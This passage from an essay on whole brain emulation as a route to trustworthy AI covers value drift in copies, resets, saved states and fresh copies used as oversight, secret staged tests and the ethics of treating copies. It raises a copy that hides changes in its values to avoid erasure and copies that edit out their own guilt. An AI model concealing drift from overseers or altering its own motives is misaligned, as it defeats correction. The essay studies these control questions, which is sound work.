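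Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules. When the rules agreed, the patients answered normally. When a rule against harming people conflicted with one about saving lives, they lacked the emotional reaction that usually stops people from endorsing the harm. A copy with a similar fault could do very well in an interview about ethics if none of the questions involved such a conflict.

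This evidence applies to emulations less well than the drug experiments do, because losing a piece of brain is a much bigger change than a small error in a model. The answers also don't show that the patients were dangerous, since some moral philosophers would agree with them. The patients' lack of empathy and guilt is more worrying.

Damage to another part of the brain can have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, were less willing than others to harm one person for the greater good. Engineers who knew that a copy had an error couldn't tell which way its morals would shift unless they also knew where the error was.

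### Changes that take years to appear

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. Some of them develop an impulse control disorder and begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. A study of 3,090 patients, reported by MDedge, found such disorders in 17 percent of those on dopamine agonists and 7 percent of the others, an odds ratio of 2.72. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found similar rates, 15.4 and 6.9 percent, among 470 patients in Luxembourg.

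Doctors hadn't assigned the drugs at random in either study, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the patients. The timing is especially relevant to emulation. In one group of patients who were free of these disorders at the start, 39 percent of those on dopamine agonists developed one within four years. The disorders appeared a median of 23 months after patients started the drug, so testing them after a month would have missed most of the cases.

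Since dopamine affects how synapses change, these patients may be the closest thing in medicine to people with slightly wrong update rules. The comparison is limited because they already had a brain disease, most people on the drugs had no such disorder, and compulsive shopping mainly harms the shopper and their family. The change isn't always permanent either. In a four-year study, *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson’s disease*, the problems went away in nearly 30 percent of the patients researchers saw again and persisted in 13 percent. These studies are good evidence that a physical change can affect someone's character after a long delay, but they give little reason to think it would make a gentle person violent.

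### Parts that never came from a person

If engineers can't measure some part of a brain, they may be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning. They would put an adjustable component in place of the missing part and let a program tune it until the whole model performed well.

A copy should share a person's values because its parts work as the person's did. Trained components weaken this reason, because each one only has to get good results in training, and many different components might do that. Few of them would work like the human part, and the others could behave very differently in situations the training didn't cover. It is also easier to train a model to be useful than to be like a particular person, because usefulness is easier to measure. Each trained component could therefore make the copy more capable without making it more human.

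The update rules are a likely place for such a gap because they are so hard to measure. A copy with accurate wiring but trained substitutes for its update rules would be just like the person for half a minute at a time. But the substitutes would determine how it learned everything, and after some years much of its mind would have come from that learning.

Some uses of machine learning are much less worrying. Software that traces neurons through a stack of images adds nothing inhuman to the copy if the tracing is right, and people can check it against the images. A program that predicts a synapse's strength from its appearance is riskier, but researchers can test it on real synapses it wasn't trained on. The worst case is a component that engineers tune only for the model's overall performance. The virtual fly walked even with a worm's connectome, which shows that such performance may depend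 very little on the original brain.

Defenders of machine learning can reply that enough data would leave little room for inhuman solutions. If a component had to match recordings from thousands of real neurons, including when experimenters switch some of them off, it would probably work much as neurons do. This approach could well succeed in small animals. The argument is less convincing for people, and for slow learning in any animal, because engineers have the least data on the gaps they would most need to fill.

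### Life as software

Even if every part were accurate, the copy would live in a way no human has. The person's old attachments might last for a while, but the copy would also need to form new ones, and someone who never needs anyone's care may not form them as easily. There is no direct evidence on this, since even the richest and healthiest people eventually need help.

The copy might also be lonely. Long periods of solitary confinement damage many prisoners' mental health, and a copy that spoke only to the staff who tested it could be nearly as isolated. A good simulated world with regular visitors might prevent this.

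Other copies of the same person could keep it company, but they would share the original's blind spots and any errors in the model. If they all made the same mistake, each might take the others' agreement as evidence that it was right. The earlier estimate of the risk from a hundred copies assumed that they changed independently. If all hundred had the same faulty update rules and did similar work, they could go wrong at about the same time, leaving no sound copies to restrain them.

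A copy with access to its own settings might be able to edit itself, and could make permanent changes like those that citalopram and levodopa made for a few hours. If it found guilt distracting and reduced it by 5 percent, it would then feel slightly less guilty about the next cut. After 20 such cuts, it would have about 36 percent (0.95²⁰) of the guilt it started with.

### Would it live faster than people?

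People who hope for or fear copies often assume that the copies would think very fast. At a thousand times human speed, a copy that waited one minute for a colleague's reply would feel it as almost 17 hours. It would also have a thousand years to change for every year that passed outside.

The first copies would probably be much slower, running at one to five times human speed according to a 2026 estimate. The estimate assumes a computer with about 20,000 chips, each handling 4.3 million neurons. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Each chip takes about 11 microseconds to calculate one step for its neurons, and then all the chips must exchange spikes before starting the next step.

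At five times human speed, the chips would have 20 microseconds for each step. The neurons would take 11 of those, leaving nine for exchanging messages and updating synapses. At ten times human speed, the chips would have 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone need. More chips would shorten the calculation but make each copy more expensive. Beyond about a hundred times human speed, a single message between chips would take up the whole step.

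Better hardware or a simpler model could raise these limits, and a more detailed model could lower them. Nobody has run even a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain at normal speed. But if the estimate is roughly right, it weakens several arguments. At five times human speed, each copy in Salamon and Shulman's example would get 20 years of working time instead of 4,000. A copy at that speed would have much less time to change before anyone checked on it. If a person took one minute to reply, the copy would experience only a five-minute wait, so it could have fairly normal friendships.

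The low speed would make some safety tests harder, though. One way to look for faulty update rules is to run a copy for a long time and see how it changes, but testing ten years of the copy's life would take at least two years.

### When the copies compete

The values of a whole population could change even if no copy's values did. Suppose that one in 100 copies comes from someone who cuts corners to finish a job, while the rest come from scrupulous people. Customers see only how quickly the work gets done. In each round of copying, the corner-cutters therefore multiply by 20 percent more than the others. If their share starts at *x*, their share after *n* rounds is:

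*1.2ⁿx ÷ (1.2ⁿx + 1 − x)*

They make up 49 percent of the population after 25 rounds and 99 percent after 50. Researchers who followed each copy would find that its values never changed.

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy shaped by this kind of selection. Employers make many copies of the most productive workers, so most of the population comes from a small number of exceptional people. Competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running a copy, and many copies exist only long enough to finish one task. Employers would have chosen these workers for their output rather than their kindness, though the workers might still be pleasant.

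In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that selection could favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such members could cooperate more closely than ordinary people do. They could also be dangerous to everyone else, since threats of death wouldn't deter them.

Selection could also favour copies that had edited themselves. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, raised the possibility of highly capable emulations that "aren't quite human". He asked what would happen if a copy gained an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. For example, if feeling less guilt made copies more productive, employers might order more copies of the few that had edited out their guilt, even if most copies refused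 to.

Selection could improve safety instead if customers wanted honest copies and could recognise them. The outcome depends on who decides which copies to make and how much they know about each one. Early copies would be expensive, which would help for a while. If each one needed 20,000 chips, there couldn't be many, and people would have time to examine one carefully before ordering another.

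## Could its values be held steady, and at what cost to the copy?

Engineers could probably keep a copy's values close to where they started by saving it on its first day and restoring that state whenever they liked. Nobody can do that to a person, and it is the best reply to the worry that a copy would change its idea of harm. But a copy that is repeatedly reset learns little from its work, and if it has interests of its own, its makers may wrong it each time they reset it.

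### What a saved copy is good for

A copy's makers could check whether its values had changed by saving its state, later running the saved version beside the current one, and putting the same case to both. By the earlier estimate, a saved state would take 1 to 3 petabytes. Nobody can check a person this way. If Ruth starts locking her father's front door, we can't ask the Ruth of five years ago what she thinks of it.

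*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that once machines can do whatever people can, an institution could preserve a detailed set of values, and act on them, for millions of years and plausibly trillions. Most of the paper concerns newly designed AI, but it treats a stored human mind as one way to record values too complicated to write down. People could ask a stored mind what it thought of a new technology, which readers of the Bible can't do with the people who wrote it.

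Keeping the file intact is the easy part. Suppose each bit (a one or a zero) has a one in a million chance of flipping in a given year, and engineers keep several backups and correct every bit once a year by majority vote. With three backups, a bit goes wrong only if at least two of the three flip, which has a chance of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. A petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about 24,000 would still go wrong each year. With five backups, the chance that even one bit goes wrong in a year is about 8 percent. Better methods of error correction need less space, and engineers can keep the backups in different countries in case of an earthquake.

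None of this stops a *running* copy from changing. Error correction guards against computing mistakes, but a copy would also change by learning, which happens when the computer is working correctly. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts this, and lists hunger, ageing, social pressure and new information among the things that change people's values. A copy's makers could spare it hunger and perhaps ageing, but it could hardly do a job without meeting people and learning new things.

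The proposed solution is to give the most power to the copies that have changed least. For an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy from the saved state, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. Fresh copies would also supervise the experienced ones, and could stop anything that looked catastrophic even if they didn't understand every detail of the work. A majority vote among copies with slightly different experiences would cancel out random changes, but it wouldn't help if faulty update rules changed them all in the same way.

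With a saved copy, testers could also check whether the original would approve of a change in its values after seeing the same evidence. For people, this is only a thought experiment. If someone had saved John Newton as a young slave captain, testers could start 50 copies of him and show each one the same ten pieces of evidence about the slave trade in a different order. If 48 came to condemn the trade, as the older Newton did, he had probably learned something. If only 25 did, his change of mind may have depended heavily on which evidence he saw first. *AGI and Lock-in* treats that kind of dependence on order as one sign that values have drifted. But the copies would all share Newton's blind spots, so even a unanimous result wouldn't prove him right.

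Saved copies could also help with secret tests, because another copy of the same person would be good at spotting details that might reveal a situation was staged. Some situations would still be very hard to stage, such as ten years of real power over other people.

### Changing the motives directly

According to a 2020 blog summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs could influence a copy's motives, as real drugs already influence human motives to a limited extent. One candidate is citalopram, the antidepressant that made volunteers less willing to hurt a stranger for money. Engineers could first give a simulated dose to a spare copy, observe it for a year, and discard the change if it went badly.

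A drug like this would change how much the copy minded causing harm, but that may be the wrong thing to change. In the formula for Ruth's conscience, *c = w × (h − p × k)*, raising *w* makes her care more about harm. Suppose she no longer counts lost freedom as a harm, so *h* is 4, and thinks a fall is twice as likely as before, so *p* is 0.1. With *k* at 50, the part in brackets is 4 − 5, or −1. Because *c* is now negative, she feels she should lock the door, and doubling *w* would make her twice as keen to do it.

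A more general problem with editing is that it weakens the reason to trust a copy. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that engineers might modify emulations to be more devoted to a shared goal, because ordinary copies would each care about their own happiness and could end up in conflict. But people have reason to trust an exact copy because they know the person it came from, and they don't have decades of experience with the edited version.

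### What resets do to the odds

Resets sound as if they would prevent dangerous changes. In the simplest case they only cut them short. Take a hundred copies that work for ten years, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a dangerous change. If nobody resets them, the expected number of changed copies at the end is:

*100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.6*

Suppose engineers reset every copy at the end of each month. Each copy's monthly risk is about 0.084 percent, and the hundred copies run for a total of 12,000 months, so about ten dangerous changes still happen.

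| | No resets | Monthly resets |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes over ten years | About 10 | About 10 |
| Changed copies after the last reset | About 10 | None |
| Longest a change can last | Ten years | One month |
| Total time that changed copies spend running | About 49 years | About 5 months |

How much monthly resets help depends on how long a changed copy needs to do damage. If it needs six weeks to prepare, the resets stop it every time. If it needs one week, about eight of the ten would still have time. If it only has to unlock a door or send an email, the resets achieve almost nothing.

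Resets make dangerous changes rarer only if the risk grows with the time since the last reset. Suppose that the yearly risk starts at zero and rises steadily, so that after *t* years it is *a* × *t*. Over *T* years without a reset, the total risk is roughly:

*½aT²*

With *n* equal periods, each ending in a reset, it becomes:

*n × ½a(T/n)² = ½aT²/n*

The resets therefore divide the risk by *n*. If each copy had a 10 percent risk over ten years without resets, splitting that time into 120 monthly periods would reduce the risk to less than 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one of the hundred copies would change would be about one in twelve.

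Some dangers probably do grow over time. A fault in a copy's update rules might take years to show, as the compulsions of some Parkinson's patients did. Loneliness and exhaustion build up too. But a persuasive stranger can change someone's mind in an afternoon, and that could happen as easily in the first week as in the hundredth.

Frequent resets could make things worse. A copy that has been swindled will normally be more careful next time. A reset copy won't remember the swindle, so the same trick will work on it again, and on the other 99 copies as well. Waking up as software might also be the most disturbing moment of a copy's life. If so, monthly resets would mean the staff had to manage that moment 12,000 times instead of a hundred.

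### What the copy can't learn

A copy with a month's memory could answer customers' questions or check a proof. It would struggle to run a research project, because every month it would have to learn from notes what it had been doing. In his paper on superorganisms, Shulman describes a way round this. Once a copy has learned what a job requires, its makers save it again and use the new version for the rest of the work. But the new version also contains any other changes in the copy, so its makers have to test it thoroughly before relying on it.

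This might work well for skills. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that researchers find the smallest change that gives a trusted system a new skill, then test the result. Moral learning is harder because the change in values is what the copy has learned. Leaving the copy notes wouldn't help much either. If engineers had kept resetting Newton to the 1750s, he might have read a note in his own handwriting calling his trade monstrous and assumed he had been ill when he wrote it.

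An institution that feared change enough could go further and forbid its copies to think about troubling arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that values that make no sense on reflection could last indefinitely if nobody was allowed to reflect, but expresses hope that few institutions would choose this. The paper also says it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to, though it acknowledges that no argument rules out every source.

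Holding a copy's values steady would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Shulman imagines a government that staffs its army and police with copies of one saved mind and replaces each copy after a short period of work. Human tyrannies often fall because soldiers change their minds about whom they are willing to shoot, but this force would never lose its resolve or change sides. It could protect a democratic constitution or keep a tyranny in power permanently.

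### Which version should decide?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit a great estate in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing, but in middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

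Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that the older man can't release her, because she made her promise to the young one. Someone who volunteers for copying might likewise ask the engineers to promise to reset the copy if it ever stops caring about other people.

The story is persuasive partly because most readers prefer the young man's ideals. The young Newton could have made his wife promise to keep his money in slave ships, whatever he said later. That promise would have been just as solemn, but it would have been better for her to break it. So neither the earlier self nor the later one has more authority just because of when it existed. The later self has seen more of life, but it may also have grown selfish.

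It also matters that the Russian's document takes away only the land. The older man keeps his memories and his new opinions, and he can still argue with his wife about them. A reset takes away the opinions as well. The closest equivalent for a copy would be to remove it from its job and cut off its access to anything dangerous, but let it go on living. That would protect other people about as well as a reset if the staff noticed the change in time. The young man has a good claim to decide what happens to power that the older man has only because of him, but a much weaker claim to decide what the older man may think.

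The staff could run the earlier version of the copy and ask it to release them from their promise, whereas the Russian's wife couldn't consult her husband's younger self. This would be worth doing, though the earlier version would be judging its own case. It would also matter who controlled the reset, because a company that owned a copy would be tempted to treat any request for wages as a sign that the copy's values had drifted.

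### Is a reset a kind of death?

All this assumes that the copy has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Nobody knows whether it would, partly because nobody knows whether it would be conscious.

Researchers will probably emulate animals before people. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) says the moral status of these emulations is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. Quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail comes from the same "cruel impulse" as pinching a real one.

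The same analogy suggests treating a copy of a person as one would treat the person. People readily agree to sedatives that leave them with no memory of an hour in surgery, and resetting the copy after an hour's work might be no worse. Few people would agree to a reset after ten years, which would erase friendships, skills and perhaps a change of heart.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who goes through this has died. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might see a reset to last night's state as no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it.

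The 12,000 resets in the example above amount to 12,000 deaths if each one ends a life. If a reset only makes a copy forget a month, the copies lose a thousand years of experience in total. That is far less terrible than 12,000 deaths, but it is still a great deal to take from a hundred people.

Sandberg also worries about the harm that developing the technology could cause, since the first attempts to copy a person would probably go wrong. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," he says in Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*.

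### Can people make a copy safe and treat it well?

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to align an AI and also treat it ethically. In their story, a company builds Emma, a brain emulation, in 2080 from the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is barely coherent, and the company adjusts her by trial and error for what would be millions of years of human experience. To test whether she is safe, it tricks her into believing that she has escaped, gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erases her memory and alters her mind whenever she makes the wrong choice. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see if her values hold, and eventually sells her.

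Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in the story. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, watches, exploits, confines and stunts her, and it gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They add that there may be harms nobody has thought of, because Emma's mind isn't quite like a human's.

Some of this wouldn't apply to an exact copy, which would start with one person's working mind and so wouldn't need millions of years of repair. But many of the wrongs come from ordinary safety measures, and a copy's makers would want to use those measures too:

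| Safety measure | Possible wrong | What might reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging an escape to see what the copy does | Deception | Warning the volunteer that there will be secret tests | The copy can never be sure what is real |
| Reading its brain activity | Surveillance | Limiting who sees the results | It has no private thoughts |
| Editing its motives | Brainwashing | Asking it to approve each edit | An edit could make it approve |
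| Keeping it away from the outside world | Confinement | A pleasant simulated world, with visitors | It is still an innocent prisoner |
| Resetting it | Destruction | Pausing and storing the later version | Someone has to restart it one day |

The company might reply that Emma's life is good on the whole, and that it wouldn't have created her without the tests. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for her happiness, since most shoppers buy the cheaper meat rather than pay for better treatment of animals. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify punching a colleague on the grounds that he had once supported her pay rise. A happy life for the final Emma also doesn't help the earlier Emmas the company deleted.

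Another reply is that mistreating Emma is the lesser evil, because an unsafe emulation could be a disaster for everyone, or because a less scrupulous company would otherwise build one first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way about its rivals, they create the race they fear. That answers the commercial excuse well, but the safety argument is harder to dismiss, because governments do sometimes quarantine innocent people who carry a dangerous disease. Bradley and Saad would say that the company can't plead self-defence against a danger it chose to create. This is a strong reason not to create Emma, but once she exists, the staff still have to decide whether to let her out.

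Doubt about whether Emma is conscious also isn't enough to dismiss the concern. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter about as much as a person's below 1 percent, and they argue that even 1 percent would be too high to ignore. If each of the 12,000 resets had a 1 percent chance of killing someone, the expected number of deaths would be 120.

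Consent is the most promising reply for an exact copy. A volunteer can agree before the scan, after hearing about the secret tests and the resets, and the copy will wake up remembering that it agreed. Emma can't agree in advance because the process itself gives her the ability to agree.

But volunteers in medical research can change their minds and leave. A copy might decide after three weeks that it has had enough. If the staff reset it, it would be willing to start again, and three weeks later it would probably want to stop again. They could repeat this for ten years, each time getting sincere consent that the copy later withdraws. An honest arrangement would have to count the later answer. At the very least, the staff would have to tell each new copy what the last one said.

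Bradley and Saad would like people to delay making such systems until these problems are solved. If that proves unrealistic, one of their suggestions is a tax that rises with the signs that a system has moral status and with how badly its owner's treatment would wrong it if it did.

The staff could also treat copies less harshly by pausing and storing them instead of erasing them. Storing all 12,000 monthly versions would take 12 to 36 exabytes, about as much as the compressed images from one brain scan. Storing only the ten or so that had changed dangerously would take 10 to 30 petabytes. Bradley and Saad are wary of backups because nobody can guarantee that a future owner won't delete them. A paused copy also benefits from being stored only if somebody eventually runs it again.

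Better treatment might make the copy safer as well. If the staff erased every version whose values had changed, a copy that noticed a change in itself would have a strong reason to hide it. If they promised instead to keep the copy running in a job with less power, it would have much less to lose by telling them.

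## Would brain copies come in time, and would the work towards them add danger?

Brain copies probably won't arrive in time to reduce the danger from other AI. Most forecasts put human-level AI before the first copy of a human brain, and a copy would cost far more to run than an AI that could do the same work. A long halt in AI development would make copies more likely to arrive in time. Research on brain copying could also make other AI more dangerous, because developers could use parts of the brain's design in their AI without copying any person's values. People who have thought about this disagree widely about how much danger it would add.

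### When might a copy arrive?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the date by having a computer generate 100,000 possible futures. For each one, the program drew random values for how much computing power a brain model needs, how quickly computers improve, how much a project can spend and how long the research takes. An emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

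*T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)*

Half of the futures that produced an emulation did so before 2064. The middle half of the arrival dates ran from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4 percent were before 2040.

The 2064 figure leaves out the 20 percent of futures in which computers never became powerful enough. It also assumes that neuroscientists will eventually work out how to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg says the inputs are largely his own guesses. An earlier version, with older data on computers, gave 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson complained that in the model, the cost of computing soon stops falling for good. If costs kept falling, fewer futures would fail for lack of computing power.

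Schons thinks the first human emulation could run earlier, by the late 2040s, but he calls this optimistic and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The late-2040s date also depends on researchers first emulating a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's.

Neuroscientists are much less hopeful. In the survey reported in *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by 2045 and of a human emulation by 2125. Respondents chose from a list with no years between 2095 and 2125, so the human date is less precise than it looks.

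In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. This estimate doesn't cover when that might happen. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in this field are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

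For human-level AI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, collected the main forecasts as they stood early in the year. Different forecasters mean different things by "human-level":

| Forecast | Central date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's model | 2064 | First human emulation, if there ever is one |
| Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human emulation |
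| Neuroscientists in *What are memories made of?* | 2125 | An emulation of at least one human |
| Prediction markets, and models based on computing power | 2030s | Human-level AI, under various definitions |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | 2047 | Machines that outperform people at every task |
| The same survey | 2116 | Machines doing all jobs, which requires businesses to adopt them |

Given these dates, emulation comes first only if the most optimistic forecast for it is right and AI develops fairly slowly. The 2047 date for AI is also old, as it comes from a 2023 survey, whose median date was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's. By early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years.

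None of the emulation dates is specifically for an exact copy. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic because engineers will have to combine data from many brains, so an exact copy would come later.

Brain copies may have to arrive before human-level AI does. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could become dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity and biology before it matches human abilities overall. The date of 2116 is therefore not very reassuring, because it depends partly on how quickly businesses change.

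### Could advanced AI build a copy quickly?

If AI arrives first, people could ask it to finish the research on emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that this would still take about a year or more. A superintelligent AI might trace neurons and design experiments with little effort, but it would have to wait for biological processes to finish.

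Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and experiments on their update rules could begin only after that. The results would have to work in a mouse before it made sense to destroy a human brain by scanning it. Technicians or robots would then cut the brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. Each block needs four or five days of soaking, swelling and staining, and about an hour and a half of handling. The handling adds up to 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people.

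Most of these steps have to happen in order. The memo's author estimates a minimum of about six months, if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but says it could easily take more than a year. The estimate assumes that even a superintelligent AI couldn't find a much better way to scan a brain, which the author admits to not having studied very hard. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up emulation much, because much of the work involves handling living tissue and depends on skills that take people years to learn.

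A year is short by the standards of neuroscience, but other AI could improve a great deal in that time. A careful team would also need longer, because checking that the copy stayed like the original as it learned could take years.

### Why would a copy cost $40,000 an hour?

The memo's figure comes from a simple formula:

*cost per hour = (memory the copy needs ÷ memory per chip) × hourly price of a chip*

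The author assumes chips with 80 gigabytes of memory that rent for $2 an hour. The amount of memory depends mainly on how many synapses engineers keep:

| What engineers keep | Memory | Chips (rounded) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the synapses | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| All but some of the weakest | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Only the stronger ones | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

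The $40,000 figure is therefore for a copy that lacks some synapses. The author notes that nobody has shown detailed brain models still work properly without them. An exact copy might need every synapse, which would double the price.

All three figures are also based on the assumption that the program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If it updated every synapse at every step, a copy would need 400,000 to a million chips and cost $800,000 to $2 million an hour. The saving depends on how quickly thousands of chips can exchange spikes, which the author calls the main uncertainty in the calculation.

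Even at $40,000 an hour, a brain copy would be a very expensive worker. If it ran at one to five times human speed, the work a human does in an hour would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 a senior professional costs. AI would be cheaper by an even wider margin, since the same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Such a model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while a brain copy would need several hours and cost roughly a million times as much.

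If better chips halved the cost of a copy every two years, it would become as cheap as the professional after 11 to 15 years. But other AI would get cheaper too, and it wouldn't have to simulate the parts of a brain that help control digestion.

Engineers could also train a smaller neural network to imitate the copy, a method called distillation. According to the memo, the smaller network might reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour, but it is much less certain to reproduce how a person's beliefs develop over years. Engineers might have to run the full copy for years to collect examples of that development. The smaller network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so people would lose their main reason for trusting it.

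One copy running all year would cost about $350 million. A government could afford several, so the price wouldn't rule copies out if they were the only minds that people could trust to supervise powerful AI. But living safety researchers could do most of the work people want from their copies for about $200 an hour, and the scan needed to copy them would kill them.

The memo's author also doubts that a copy would be more trustworthy than other AI. Researchers can already examine and test AI models in detail, while small errors in a brain model might produce someone who was "effectively drunk or insane". I think this is a good objection to relying on a copy that had just been switched on, but it is too dismissive of one that had passed long tests, since people would at least know whose values it started with.

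### What would a long halt change?

According to the memo, the best case for copies is a world in which governments recognise the danger of advanced AI and agree to stop developing it further. Copies then wouldn't have to compete with AI that kept improving, and their makers would have time to test them.

The copies would still have to arrive before the halt ended. Suppose that the halt is equally likely to collapse in any month, and lasts *L* years on average. If the copies take *T* years to build, the chance that they arrive in time is:

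*e^(−T/L)*

If a halt lasts ten years on average, copies that take one year to build have a 90 percent chance of arriving in time, and copies that take 20 years have a 14 percent chance.

The timing of the halt therefore matters as much as its length. Engineers could build a copy in about a year only if AI was already advanced enough to do most of the research. If governments stopped AI development before then, copying a brain would depend on ordinary neuroscience, and the halt would probably have to last for decades.

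The memo's author also asks whether spending $100 million on emulation now would help. The estimate is that it would bring copies forward by only about nine days, because advanced AI would later redo most of the work. Multiplying three guesses gives the benefit:

- The chance that those nine days make the difference between copies arriving during the halt and arriving after it is 0.3 percent.
- The chance that the world agrees to a halt and copies are useful is 1 percent.
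- If copies do arrive in time, they reduce the risk of a catastrophe for humanity by ten percentage points.

The estimated reduction in risk is about three in a million. The author considers this poor value for $100 million, though $10 million might be worth spending. Someone who put the chance of a halt well above 1 percent could reasonably disagree.

### Could the research make other AI more dangerous?

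Some critics think that emulation research is harmful even if it never produces a copy. Their argument runs:

1. Researchers can't go straight to a whole brain emulation. They will first make partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one type of neuron changes over weeks.
2. Some partial emulations will contain part of what makes human brains so capable.
3. AI developers will learn about them and use them.
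4. The resulting AI will be more capable but won't have a person's values, because those come only with a nearly complete copy.
5. So the research makes AI more dangerous unless it succeeds completely, which is unlikely.

The first step is hard to deny, since nobody would scan a person before testing the methods on something smaller. The fourth step fits Eth's J-shaped curve, in which machines become less safe as they become more like a brain, then safer once they are very similar to one.

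Researchers could try to block the third step by keeping their work secret. The critics doubt that a project this big could stay secret for many years. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and even the news that a method worked would help rivals.

Another option would be to emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out learning. The critics reply that such a copy would be accurate for perhaps half a minute and about as useful as the language models people already have. This is a problem for anyone who wants a safe copy, because the learning rules it needs are probably also what AI developers would most like to have.

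The second and third steps are less certain, because AI developers may not need anything from the brain. The memo's author lists 20 major advances in AI and finds that only two owe much to neuroscience. One is the basic idea of a neural network (1958), and the other is a type of network often used to recognise images (1989). From this and other evidence, the author guesses that neuroscience is responsible for about 3 percent of current progress in AI. Spending $100 million on emulation would add about 7 percent to a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The effect would be to bring advanced AI forward by:

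*0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days*

Other plausible inputs give answers from 0.2 to 4 days. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendix containing this calculation, and the author describes the estimates as rough.

The estimate is a fair reason not to worry about a modest research programme. Schons thinks it would take about a hundred million dollars to emulate an insect or a young fish. A human emulation would cost hundreds of times as much, and the danger might not grow in proportion. The critics can argue that neuroscience has given AI developers little so far because nobody yet understands how the brain learns, and that this would change if emulation research began to succeed.

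Both sides' predictions depend on how AI develops without help from brain research. If current methods soon lead to human-level AI, developers won't need partial emulations, and whole ones will come too late. If those methods stall, whole-brain copies are more likely to arrive first, but partial emulations also become much more useful for advancing AI, so the research could do both the most good and the most harm.

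### Would maps of the brain help with safety?

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) accepts much of the critics' argument. He expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build other brain-like AI, and that somebody would probably build such AI before anyone emulated a brain. But he thinks mapping the brain's wiring would make AI safer.

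In Byrnes's theory, the cortex and some other regions of the brain learn, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, supply inborn drives, including the social instincts from which compassion and friendship develop. Understanding how the learning regions work could lead directly to very capable AI. If engineers understood those regions before the drives, they could build a powerful learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the drives first.

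He thinks wiring maps would help them do this. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one brain has learned, and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map would help researchers work out what each one does.

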